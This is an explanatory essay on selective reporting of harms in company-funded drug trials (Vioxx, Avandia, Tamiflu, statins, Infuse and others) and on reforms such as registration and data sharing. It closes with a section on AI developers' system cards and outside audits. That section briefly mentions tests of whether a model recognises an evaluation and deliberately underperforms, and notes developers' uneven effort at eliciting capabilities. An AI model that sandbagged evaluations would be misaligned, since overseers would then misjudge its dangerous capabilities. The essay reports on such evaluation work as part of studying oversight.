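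About 30,000 reprints of the article were bought. In December 2001, most of the 58 doctors at a workshop in Switzerland did not know that it was seriously biased. The article also did not fully report serious adverse events, according to Therapeutics Initiative's *COX-2 inhibitors update* (2002). In the FDA's data, the share of patients who had serious events other than ulcer complications was about one percentage point higher on celecoxib than on the older drugs, though chance could explain the difference.

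Later evidence has been more favourable to celecoxib. Moore and colleagues, who used Pfizer's full trial reports, found fewer ulcers and less stomach upset on celecoxib than on older painkillers. Yeomans, Graham and colleagues (2018), in *Gastrointestinal events in arthritis patients treated with celecoxib, ibuprofen or naproxen*, reported on 24,081 people in PRECISION, a trial that the FDA required and Pfizer sponsored. During treatment and the 30 days afterwards, serious stomach or bowel problems affected 0.34% of people on celecoxib, 0.74% on ibuprofen and 0.66% on naproxen. In the intention-to-treat analysis, the confidence intervals included the possibility of no difference. Patients also took a stomach-protecting drug, and their celecoxib doses were much lower than in CLASS. Celecoxib is probably somewhat gentler on the stomach at these doses, even though CLASS did not show it.

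### Rosiglitazone and heart attacks

GSK's 2004 settlement with New York over paroxetine required the company to post the results of its trials of other drugs too, including rosiglitazone (Avandia), a diabetes drug whose annual sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006. Nissen and Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic pooled 42 rosiglitazone trials with 27,847 patients. Gøtzsche (2011) reports in *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* that 27 of the trials were unpublished. In May 2007 Nissen and Wolski reported that the odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on rosiglitazone as on the alternatives (interval 1.03 to 1.98). For death from heart disease or stroke, the ratio was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74).

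GSK had already pooled its own trials and sent the results to US and European regulators in 2006. Its analysis also pointed to a higher risk of heart problems, but the regulators did not publish it because they treated company data as confidential.

GSK disputed Nissen and Wolski's findings and pointed to RECORD, its own unfinished trial of heart safety. A peer reviewer had broken the rules by faxing their manuscript to the company before publication. Two weeks after the paper appeared, researchers funded by GSK published early results from RECORD and called them inconclusive.

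The 2007 estimate was fragile because it rested on only 158 heart attacks. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) warned in *Rosiglitazone* that results based on so few events can change substantially with the method of analysis. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials with the same problem. In 15 of the trials, nobody had a heart attack or similar event, and in another 21 such events occurred in only one treatment group.

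Suppose one of 200 people on a drug has a heart attack and none of 100 people on placebo does. Calculating the odds ratio would require dividing by zero, so statisticians add a small number to each count. If they add 0.5 to every count, the odds ratio is about 1.5. If they add amounts proportional to the size of each group (0.67 for the drug and 0.33 for placebo), it is about 2.5. Both methods are reasonable, and neither makes much difference in a trial with hundreds of heart attacks. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reported that some alternative methods made the increase in heart attacks in the rosiglitazone data no longer statistically significant.

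### The second look at RECORD

The RECORD trial randomly assigned 4,447 people with diabetes to take either rosiglitazone plus one of two older drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea, or both older drugs together. In the final results, released in 2009, hospital admissions and deaths due to heart and circulation problems were about equally common in both groups (hazard ratio 0.99, interval 0.85 to 1.16), according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*.

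But doctors and patients in RECORD knew who was taking which drug, which could have affected the reporting of heart problems. Marciniak, an FDA scientist, read 549 patients' case reports and found that many heart problems were missing. Gøtzsche reports that these omissions favoured rosiglitazone four to one. In 2010 European regulators suspended the drug, and over the next year the FDA tightened its restrictions until American patients could get it only from specialist mail-order pharmacies.

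The FDA also required GSK to pay for a fresh review of the deaths, heart attacks and strokes in RECORD. Researchers at Duke University searched the trial's records for possible cases and judged them without knowing which drug each patient had taken. Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013), in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, set the two counts side by side:

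| Outcome | Original count (rosiglitazone, older drugs) | Original hazard ratio | Duke count (rosiglitazone, older drugs) | Duke hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 64, 56 | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 68, 60 | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) |
| Stroke | 46, 63 | 0.72 (0.49 to 1.06) | 50, 63 | 0.79 (0.54 to 1.14) |
| Death from heart disease, stroke or an unknown cause | 60, 71 | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18) | 88, 96 | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21) |
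| Death from any cause | 136, 157 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) | 139, 160 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) |

The Duke count added four patients with heart attacks to each group, which is hard to reconcile with a four-to-one bias in the original records. But the Duke team had little information in many cases, and its doctors thought they had enough evidence to classify only 45.5% of the deaths. They also could not count heart attacks that nobody had recorded. GSK paid for the work, and members of the original trial's steering committee helped write the article.

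In November 2013 the FDA said the RECORD data "do not confirm the signal" of extra heart attacks reported in 2007 (quoted in American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). It removed the restrictions on prescribing, and in 2015 it ended the remaining safety programme (FDA, 2015). GSK welcomed the 2013 decision and maintained that the drug was safe when used appropriately (AJMC, *FDA lifts Avandia restrictions but most find action moot*). However, the confidence interval for heart attacks in the Duke reanalysis extends to 1.59, so RECORD is also compatible with the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had estimated.

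GSK later let outside researchers apply for the data on individual patients. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used such data from 33 trials with 21,156 patients. The odds of heart failure were 1.54 times as high on rosiglitazone (interval 1.14 to 2.09), which agreed with regulators' warnings from before 2007. For heart attacks the ratio was 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51), and it fell to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) when the researchers added trials for which they had only summaries.

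Their main outcome combined heart attacks, heart failure and deaths, and the pooled ratio was 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61). This ratio compares patients within each trial. Adding up the patients across trials would show no difference, since 2.3% of each group had one of these events, but such totals can mislead when, for example, the trials with low-risk patients assigned more people to rosiglitazone than to the alternative.

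Earlier analyses had relied on GSK's summaries for 29 trials. The patient-level data showed more heart attacks than the summaries in 26 of those trials, and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five. The 2007 estimate for heart attacks was probably too high, but nobody has shown that the true increase is zero.

### Oseltamivir and the unpublished flu trials

Governments stockpiled Roche's flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) partly because they believed it prevented serious complications. Much of the evidence came from a 2003 company-sponsored article that pooled ten trials, eight of them unpublished. It reported that 0.7% of patients on oseltamivir and 1.7% on placebo went into hospital. Gøtzsche notes that the European product information described a significant reduction in complications, while the US label stated that nobody had shown one.

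Jefferson and colleagues, working for Cochrane, spent years asking Roche for the full reports, and the company released them in 2013. Their 2014 review covered 20 oseltamivir trials. In adults the drug shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. It had no clear effect on hospital admissions, or on pneumonia in the trials with the most detailed diagnoses. For every 100 adults treated, about five more vomited and four more felt nauseous. In flu-prevention trials, about one extra person in 100 had a psychiatric problem.

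Roche disagreed with the review's conclusions and stood by its data. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, funded by a foundation that had received money from Roche, analysed individual data from nine trials with 4,328 patients. Among people with confirmed flu, 0.6% of those on oseltamivir and 1.7% of those on placebo went into hospital. Jefferson and colleagues had counted everyone who was treated, including people who turned out not to have flu, partly because doctors usually prescribe the drug before they have a test result. They also suspected that oseltamivir affected the antibody test used to confirm infection, which would make the confirmed cases in the two groups hard to compare.

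In 2023, Hanula and colleagues analyzed data from 15 trials and 6,295 patients with confirmed flu. They estimated a risk ratio of 0.77 for hospital admission, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.27. The drug may prevent some admissions, but the trials do not establish the large reduction that the 2003 article reported.

### Statins and muscle pain

Patient-level data on statins mostly supported the companies' account. Many people who take these cholesterol-lowering drugs report muscle pain, and some doctors suspected that company-funded trials had missed it. In 2022 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, an academic group that pools statin trials, analysed the records of 123,940 people in 19 double-blind trials that compared a statin with placebo. Over about four years, 27.1% of people on a statin and 26.6% on placebo reported muscle pain or weakness, a ratio of 1.03 (confidence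 interval 1.01 to 1.06).

Nearly all the excess occurred in the first year, when the ratio was 1.07 and the statins caused about 11 extra cases per thousand people. At that ratio, about 100 of every 107 reports on a statin would have occurred anyway, so the drug caused roughly one in 15.

The blinding makes this result persuasive, because people who expect muscle pain should report it equally often on either pill. But some trials had run-in periods that could exclude people who tolerated statins badly, and in some the researchers didn't ask specifically about muscles. The group also wasn't fully independent, since its members included people who had run the trials, many with company money. Its agreements with the trials' owners stopped it from passing the data to other researchers.

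The group also confirmed a harm using these records. In 2024 it reported that low or moderate doses raised the rate of new diabetes diagnoses by about 10%, and high doses by about 36%. Many of the extra cases were in people whose blood sugar was already close to the threshold for diabetes.

### Two reviews of a bone-growth protein

Medtronic's rhBMP-2, sold as Infuse, is a protein that surgeons use to make bones in the spine grow together. The usual alternative is a graft from the patient's hip. Thirteen company-sponsored articles, covering 780 patients who received the protein, had reported no side effects due to it. In 2011 Carragee and colleagues compared these articles with FDA documents and other records, and estimated that the true rate of side effects was 10 to 50 times what the articles implied.

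Medtronic gave Yale University its patient-level data and paid it to arrange two independent reviews, which appeared in 2013. At the University of York, Simmonds and colleagues found that rhBMP-2 made bones fuse more often than a bone graft from the hip did, but reduced disability by only 3.5 points more on a 100-point scale, too little for most patients to notice. Fu and colleagues in Oregon concluded that the two treatments worked about equally well and had a similar overall risk of side effects in the lower spine. In the neck, rhBMP-2 caused more wound problems and trouble swallowing.

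The teams reached different estimates for cancer from the same source of data. Simmonds and colleagues gave a risk ratio of 1.98 (interval 0.86 to 4.54), and Fu and colleagues gave 3.45 after two years (1.98 to 6.00). Both estimates were based on few cases of many different cancers.

Medtronic said the reviews supported the product's approved uses. That is a reasonable description of the overall comparison with hip grafts. But Fu and colleagues also concluded that the early articles had misrepresented both benefits and harms, which can happen even when a product is not much worse than the alternative.

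### Two recent disputes

In December 2024 the BMJ published an investigation by Doshi into PLATO, AstraZeneca's trial of the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor. PLATO compared ticagrelor with clopidogrel in 18,624 people with heart attacks or unstable angina. The trial's 2009 article reported that heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular causes were 16% less frequent on ticagrelor. But they were 27% more frequent among US patients, although chance could explain that result.

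Doshi wrote that the article reported 905 deaths, while an internal company report listed 983. Some of the missing deaths occurred after the trial's follow-up ended, and others were discovered after patients withdrew consent. These totals do not show how many of the missing deaths occurred on each drug. AstraZeneca told the BMJ that it had nothing to add to an earlier statement of confidence in the trial. Independent researchers could settle much of this by reanalysing the patient-level data.

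Lykos Therapeutics wanted FDA approval to sell MDMA, also known as ecstasy, for use with psychotherapy in people with post-traumatic stress disorder. FDA reviewers found that trial staff had not recorded effects such as euphoria as adverse events if they seemed pleasant or neutral. The agency needed this information to judge how likely people were to misuse the drug. In June 2024 its advisers voted 10 to 1 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, and the FDA turned the application down that August.

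The journal *Psychopharmacology* also retracted three articles on earlier MDMA trials because of unethical conduct at one site. Lykos objected that a correction would have been enough.

### How often reanalyses change the conclusion

Ebrahim and colleagues (2014) searched for published reanalyses of randomised trials and found only 37. Thirteen of them (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original article about which patients doctors should treat. Nine of these 13 implied that doctors should treat more patients, one that they should treat fewer, and three that they should treat different patients.

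However, only five of the 37 reanalyses came from entirely independent teams. The rest involved at least one original author, who may have returned to the data to look for new benefits. Journal editors are also less likely to be interested in a reanalysis that only confirms the original result. The 35% is therefore not a good estimate of how often an independent check would change a typical trial's conclusion.

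A random sample avoids the second problem. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) drew 62 trials at random from the 292 main studies behind European drug approvals from 2017 to 2019. The researchers asked the sponsors for the data and obtained them for ten trials, after a median wait of 253 days. An analyst who had not seen the published results then reanalysed the data using each trial's protocol. The reanalyses supported the published conclusions on the main outcomes in all ten trials.

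This is encouraging, but if 26% of trials failed such a check, ten out of ten would still pass about 5% of the time. Sponsors may also have been more willing to share trials they were confident about. The reanalyses covered only primary outcomes, which usually measure benefits, so they could not have detected an omission like the missing deaths in the Alzheimer's trials of Vioxx.

Finding extra trials doesn't usually change much either. *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* reports that adding 29 trials to 20 existing reviews barely changed the average result. Only five of the comparisons counted yes-or-no outcomes such as deaths, and the sample was not limited to side effects or company trials.

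### What a fair sample would need

To estimate how often companies misreport side effects, researchers would have to choose trials at random from a complete list, such as a regulator's files. They would need the data for every trial chosen, because if sponsors can refuse, the results may describe only the trials they are willing to share. The sample should also include trials run by universities and governments, for comparison.

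Public bodies can also exaggerate harm by mistake. In December 2004 the US National Institutes of Health stopped a trial called ADAPT and announced an apparent risk of heart attacks and strokes from naproxen. Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, argued that officials had looked at the results outside the normal safety reviews and raised a false alarm. The hazard ratio for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was 1.57, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.81.

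The reanalysts would have to publish their own plan before seeing the results. If they don't, the trial's authors can easily object. *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* raises this objection in reply to critics who had reanalysed a trial of non-drug treatments. The plan should name the side effects to check, the follow-up period and the method for handling trials with few events. As in the reanalysis of Study 329, coders should not know who took which drug, and the team should read original case report forms, but it should choose the patients at random.

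If 20% of company trials and 10% of other trials seriously misreported side effects, researchers would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading the forms in Study 329 took about 11 hours per patient. At that rate, checking 50 patients in each of 400 trials would take about 215,000 hours and, at an assumed $100 an hour, cost about $21.5 million. That is roughly the median cost of one large company-funded trial.

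## Whether registration, open data and independent checks have helped

Checking a large random sample of trials would be expensive, so journals, regulators and lawmakers have mostly tried to prevent misreporting with general rules. They have told researchers to register trials in advance, post results, share records and declare their funding. Most of these rules affect only what researchers make public, not how a company designs a trial or looks for side effects. There is much more evidence on whether researchers obey the rules than on whether the rules have improved the reporting of harms.

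### Registering trials in advance

Trial registration means entering a trial and its planned outcomes in a public database before anyone knows the results. Outsiders can then see which trials are never published in a journal and whether an article's main outcome differs from the registered one. The US government opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and leading medical journals have required registration since 2005.

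*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones had.

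Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, up to 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000.

Because every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge this and do not claim that registration caused the drop. They found that placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods, so tougher comparators are an unlikely explanation. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less benefit for new treatments to add.

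The choice of outcomes also changed, but this explains little of the drop. In 16 of the earlier trials and four of the later ones, the primary outcome was a measure such as artery width, blood pressure or weight, which is usually easier to change than the death rate. Among the trials that counted deaths or illness, seven of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones. A larger problem is that a government agency funded all these trials, so they are weak evidence about how registration affects companies.

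Other comparisons conflict. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). Registration need not be the cause, since researchers who fail to register may be careless in other ways. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, a study of new cancer drugs, found that registered trials favoured the new drug as often as unregistered ones. In Oostrom's data on psychiatric drugs, the sponsorship effect was close to zero in registered trials. But *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, among trials that had posted their results on the registry, company-sponsored trials were more likely than others to have significant results.

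Registration helps only if someone compares the article with the original plan. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. On average, each article correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and included about five new outcomes that were not identified as additions. The researchers sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23.

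Registration probably does less to prevent selective reporting of side effects than of benefits. A registry entry names the outcomes that researchers planned to measure, and most side effects are not among them. An author can therefore leave out an unexpected harm without departing from the registered plan.

### Posting results under the 2007 law

The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 deals with harms more directly. It requires sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov for most trials of FDA-regulated products after the earliest stage. They usually have a year to do so after collecting the last data on the primary outcome, but can delay while seeking approval for a product. Each entry must list, by treatment group, all serious adverse events and any other adverse event that affected more than 5% of a group. A later rule added deaths from any cause. According to the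 Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, the law effectively came into force for trials with results due after January 2018.

Registry entries contain information on harms that journal articles often lack. Riveros and colleagues (2013) compared the two for 202 trials and found that 99% of the registry entries reported serious adverse events completely, compared with 63% of the articles. This is some of the best evidence that a reform has made more information on harms public. However, the sponsor still chooses the coded terms, so if a company has coded a suicide attempt as "emotional lability", the registry entry will contain the same mistake.

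More trials now post results than before the law. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* gives the share of completed trials with posted results as 36% for 2007, compared with 9% to 25% for earlier years. The median time to post fell from 29 months for 2007 trials to 10 months for 2020 trials. Part of that drop appears only because recent trials that are slow to post results are not yet counted.

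Many trials still miss the deadline for posting results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) followed 4,209 trials covered by the law and found that 41% had posted results on time and 36% had posted none. The latest official figure is somewhat better. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the registry. In March it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials.

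The law originally allowed fines of $10,000 a day, since raised for inflation, but the FDA has hardly used its powers. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, count 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The table of notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page shows no fines for the eight. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026.

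The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said companies "far too often" suppress unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who write about FDA regulation, think most failures to post results have more ordinary causes, such as staff turnover or confusion over who should post them. Sometimes the company that ran the trial no longer exists.

Universities usually have less money at stake than companies, yet they post results less often, which suggests that something other than financial motive explains at least some missing results. Lexchin, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Phase IV Drug Trials With a Canadian Site*, studied 864 trials of drugs already on sale. *Publication of clinical trials on medicinal products* gives figures for Hungary and for the whole EU register, and *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* covers 933 completed studies. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose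 cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers trials of a class of diabetes drugs.

| Trials | Company trials with results posted | Other trials with results posted |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs already on sale, at least one Canadian site | 54.8% | 13.8% |
| EU register, up to December 2016 | 68.1% | 11.0% |
| Authorised in Hungary | 73.1% | 11.1% |
| Completed in Saudi Arabia | 48% | 4% |
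| SGLT2 inhibitors for diabetes | 46.1% | 11.2% |

Some of these gaps arise because US law covers more company trials than university ones. Among the diabetes trials that the law covered, 110 of 124 had posted results. But DeVito and colleagues looked only at covered trials and still found that companies had about three times the odds of posting results on time compared with universities and other non-government sponsors.

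The gap is much smaller in journals. The counts in Lexchin and colleagues' paper imply that researchers had published 78% of the company-funded trials and 66% of the others, although the paper gives 81.8% for the company-funded trials. Companies took longer to publish, with a median of 2.0 years compared with 1.5 for the others.

Reliable posting of results means that outsiders can often check a company's article against a public list of adverse events, which they can seldom do for a university's article. It does not mean that the company's trials were fair tests of its drugs.

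### Full reports and patient data

European regulators have gone furthest in releasing full trial reports. In 2010 the European Medicines Agency began giving out clinical study reports on request, and researchers used such reports to study duloxetine and other drugs. In 2016 it also began publishing reports from new drug applications online. It suspended online publication in 2018 while moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It later made exceptions for Covid-19 products, and resumed publishing other reports in stages from 2023. Canada's regulator has published similar reports since 2019. The FDA started a pilot in 2018 but released reports on only one drug, for prostate cancer, before ending it.

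The European agency publishes the main text of each report, the protocol and the statistical methods, but not the appendices listing individual patients' adverse events. Readers can therefore find events that an article left out of its tables, but they cannot recode them the way the reanalysis of Study 329 did.

Zarin and Tse use Study 329 to show what each kind of openness can reveal. Registration would have exposed the added outcomes and the existence of other paroxetine trials in young people. Posted results would have included all the planned outcomes and all the serious adverse events. Only the detailed patient records could show that the company had coded suicidal behaviour as something milder. Many data-sharing proposals would not have revealed this, because they cover only data the company has already coded. Some also apply only to trials published in a journal, so a company could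 avoid sharing data by not publishing.

Several companies now let researchers apply for patient-level data through shared websites. GSK launched the first large one in 2013, and Johnson & Johnson has released data through Yale University since 2014. Applicants usually have to submit a research plan, sign an agreement and analyse the data on a secure server.

Few outsiders used these websites at first. Navar and colleagues (2016) found that by the end of 2015, researchers had requested data from only 505 of the 3,255 trials on three of them. Most applicants wanted to study new questions, and few wanted to check the original results. Researchers have still used the websites' data for some important safety analyses, including the 2020 reanalysis of rosiglitazone. Companies may also take more care with their tables if they expect someone to redo them, an effect that counts of requests cannot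 measure.

In July 2025 the FDA also began publishing the letters in which it declines to approve a drug. It started with about 200 letters on products it later approved, then added letters on products it had not approved and promised to release new ones promptly. FDA researchers found in 2015 that companies' public announcements of these decisions omitted about 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy.

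Some lawyers object to the new policy. RAPS's *Expert* reports that Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told an industry meeting that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations and a federal law on how agencies act. It is too early to know whether companies now describe rejections more accurately, but the letters give doctors and researchers a regulator's view of trials that might otherwise have been described only by the company.

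### Outside statisticians and safety boards

In 2005 the journal JAMA adopted a stricter rule for company-funded trials. If company employees had analysed the data, an academic statistician had to analyse them independently before JAMA would publish the article. An outside statistician with the complete data would probably have noticed that the CLASS article on celecoxib, which JAMA published in 2000, left out the later results.

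Wager and colleagues (2010) compared the three years before and after JAMA began requiring independent statistical analysis of company-funded trials. JAMA published fewer of these trials under the rule, while two rival journals had no similar drop. Companies may have submitted elsewhere to avoid the extra cost and delay, or because they did not want anyone to check the analysis. The study did not test whether the trials JAMA did publish reported harms more accurately, so it remains unclear whether the rule achieved its purpose. JAMA dropped the rule in 2013.

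Data and safety monitoring boards act while participants are still taking the drug. The board for Merck's APPROVe trial of Vioxx helped to end it early, while a longer trial of the drug in Alzheimer's disease had no board and continued. These cases suggest that boards can protect participants, but they don't show how often this happens. There seems to be no good study of whether boards would act sooner if the sponsor didn't help choose their members. Boards also have little control over what the company later publishes.

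### Reporting checklists and funding statements

CONSORT, the standard checklist for articles on randomised trials, dates from 1996. Recommendations on harms followed in 2004, and *CONSORT Harms 2022* revised them. In a 2012 Cochrane review, Lucy Turner and colleagues found that articles in journals that endorse the checklist did better on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. Those journals may also have more careful editors, which could explain some of the difference.

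Reporting of harms has improved slowly. More than a decade after the first recommendations for reporting them, most drug trial articles in leading journals still did not report who had judged whether the drug caused an adverse event.

The 2025 version of CONSORT puts some of the advice on harms into the main checklist. Hopewell and colleagues tell authors to explain how they defined and looked for harms, and to report all harms in each group. Authors should say where others can get the patient data and what part the funder played in designing, running, analysing and reporting the trial. They should also give the follow-up dates for both benefits and harms, which would have revealed the two different cut-offs in the VIGOR article.

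It is too soon to know whether the new checklist has changed what authors report. The checklist also does not prescribe how to run a trial, so an author who waited for patients to volunteer their symptoms can comply by disclosing it. Readers would then at least know that the side-effect counts are probably too low.

Funding statements are supposed to help readers judge a trial. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of these statements in an experiment with 269 American doctors. The researchers wrote summaries of trials of three invented drugs, randomly varying each trial's quality and stated funding. Some summaries named a drug company as the funder, some named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and some named no funder.

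Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had paid for its trial than if the NIH had (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.37 to 0.71). If half would prescribe it after an NIH trial, for example, about a third would after a company trial. They also rated company trials as less rigorous than trials with no stated funder, even when the methods were the same.

The doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe were about three times as high after a high-quality trial as after a medium-quality one. But they marked down company trials by a similar amount whether the methods were strong or weak. Funding statements therefore made them more sceptical of company trials in general without helping them work out which ones to distrust. This scepticism might protect patients from a drug with hidden side effects, but it might also keep them from a good one. The experiment used short summaries of invented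 drugs, and doctors may pay less attention to funding when they read a real article or hear about one from a colleague.

### Rules that change the trials themselves

None of these rules would prevent a company from running a trial that is too short or too small to detect a side effect. A regulator can prevent this by specifying what a trial must measure. After its review of antidepressants in young people, the FDA advised companies testing psychiatric drugs to use a structured questionnaire to ask participants about suicidal thoughts and behaviour throughout a trial. The results then depend less on how doctors describe what happened and how the company codes those descriptions.

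The FDA's 2008 rule on heart risks of diabetes drugs changed the size and length of trials. To meet it, saxagliptin's maker ran the SAVOR trial in more than 16,000 people. The trial revealed a risk of heart failure that earlier trials of the drug had been too small to show clearly. This is only one case, but full disclosure of the earlier trials could not have provided that evidence. The FDA replaced the rule with a broader proposal in 2020, partly because most of the large trials had found no increase in heart attacks and strokes.

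Another approach is to have someone other than the company design the trial. Italy's medicines agency has funded independent drug research since 2005, using a 5% levy on what companies spend on promotion. Nobody has yet shown whether trials funded this way detect more side effects than company trials of the same drugs.

The 2007 law also gave the FDA the power to order a company to study a drug's safety after approval. Such studies matter more when a drug reaches the market with less evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) found that 69.4% of new drugs approved in 2024 relied on a single trial, while 59.1% of those approved in 2016 relied on three or more.

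Follow-up studies often run late. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its experts objected, partly because there was little safety data. The agency ordered a study of 300 patients to look for side effects, including liver damage. By autumn 2025 only 21 had joined, according to *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026). Meanwhile, the agency had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused, and in April 2026 it proposed withdrawing approval.

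Hilzenrath found hundreds of follow-up studies behind schedule. But a 2026 article in JAMA Network Open, described in RAPS's *Study*, found that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them, and had made most of the results public. Both findings can be right, because a study can finish years late. For a side effect like liver damage, though, a delay means more patients take the drug before anyone measures the risk.

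Completed studies don't necessarily provide useful safety data either. Lexchin and colleagues cite a review of 558 company-funded studies in a German registry of research on drugs already on sale. The reviewers found no adverse drug reaction reports from any of them. They did not examine studies with other funding, which might have been no better.

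## What AI developers report about tests of their own models

AI developers also test the abilities and safety of their own models and decide what to publish about the results. They usually report these developer-run evaluations in a system card, a document released with the model. Researchers have studied system cards for only a few years and have learned more about what developers leave out than about whether the published results are too favourable.

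### How a developer tests and reports on a model

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

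*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the model's system card, covering dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards, and the model's behaviour as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. The previous version's card was more than 200 pages long, according to another review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

Anthropic makes most of the decisions behind the card. With biological weapons, for example, the company wrote the policy that sets the capability thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. Its staff choose the tests, run them and judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. They decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the two, which concerns help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

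Test results also depend on how hard the testers try to get the model's best performance, an effort developers call elicitation. A model given poor instructions or too little computing time will look less capable than it is. Developers want high scores on coding tests and low scores on weapons tests, so they have more reason to try hard on the coding tests.

A developer may also choose the words that describe the risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned behaviour to "low". A reader who saw only "low" could miss that the rating had gone up.

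Developers can correct system cards quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and listed several corrections two days later, including to figures labeled with the wrong model. The journal that published Study 329 took 24 years to attach its first formal notice to the article. But no journal editor or regulator has to approve a system card before it is published.

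Outsiders run some of the tests. The card for version 5.2 includes results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on outside testing for three kinds of misuse: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also has a section on whether the model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

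A developer may control what outside reviewers see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a METR review in which the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and could not check it against the underlying records. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. The reviewers called the review "relatively lightweight" and expected different terms in future.

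### Audits of what developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a project that scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models. For the 2023 first edition, the researchers chose 100 items that a company could make public and checked what ten companies had published. They let the companies dispute their scores before publication.

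The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when 14 companies submitted reports for scoring, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 13 companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they had used, and how people used their models after release. Information about use matters for safety because some harms appear only once many people use a product.

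Part of the fall came from changes to the index itself, since the 2025 edition had new items and new companies. The scores also measure disclosure, not accuracy or quality, so a company could score well by fully describing a weak safety test.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders evaluate, using 186 reports that developers released with their models, 183 sources published after release, and interviews with developers. The topics included bias, privacy, environmental impact and the treatment of workers. Developers' reporting was sparse and had declined in some areas, including bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but could not find out where the training data came from or how much the training cost.

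The developers interviewed said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. This suggests that neglect explains some omissions. But the study was about social impacts, so its findings may not hold for dangerous capabilities, on which some developers publish long chapters.

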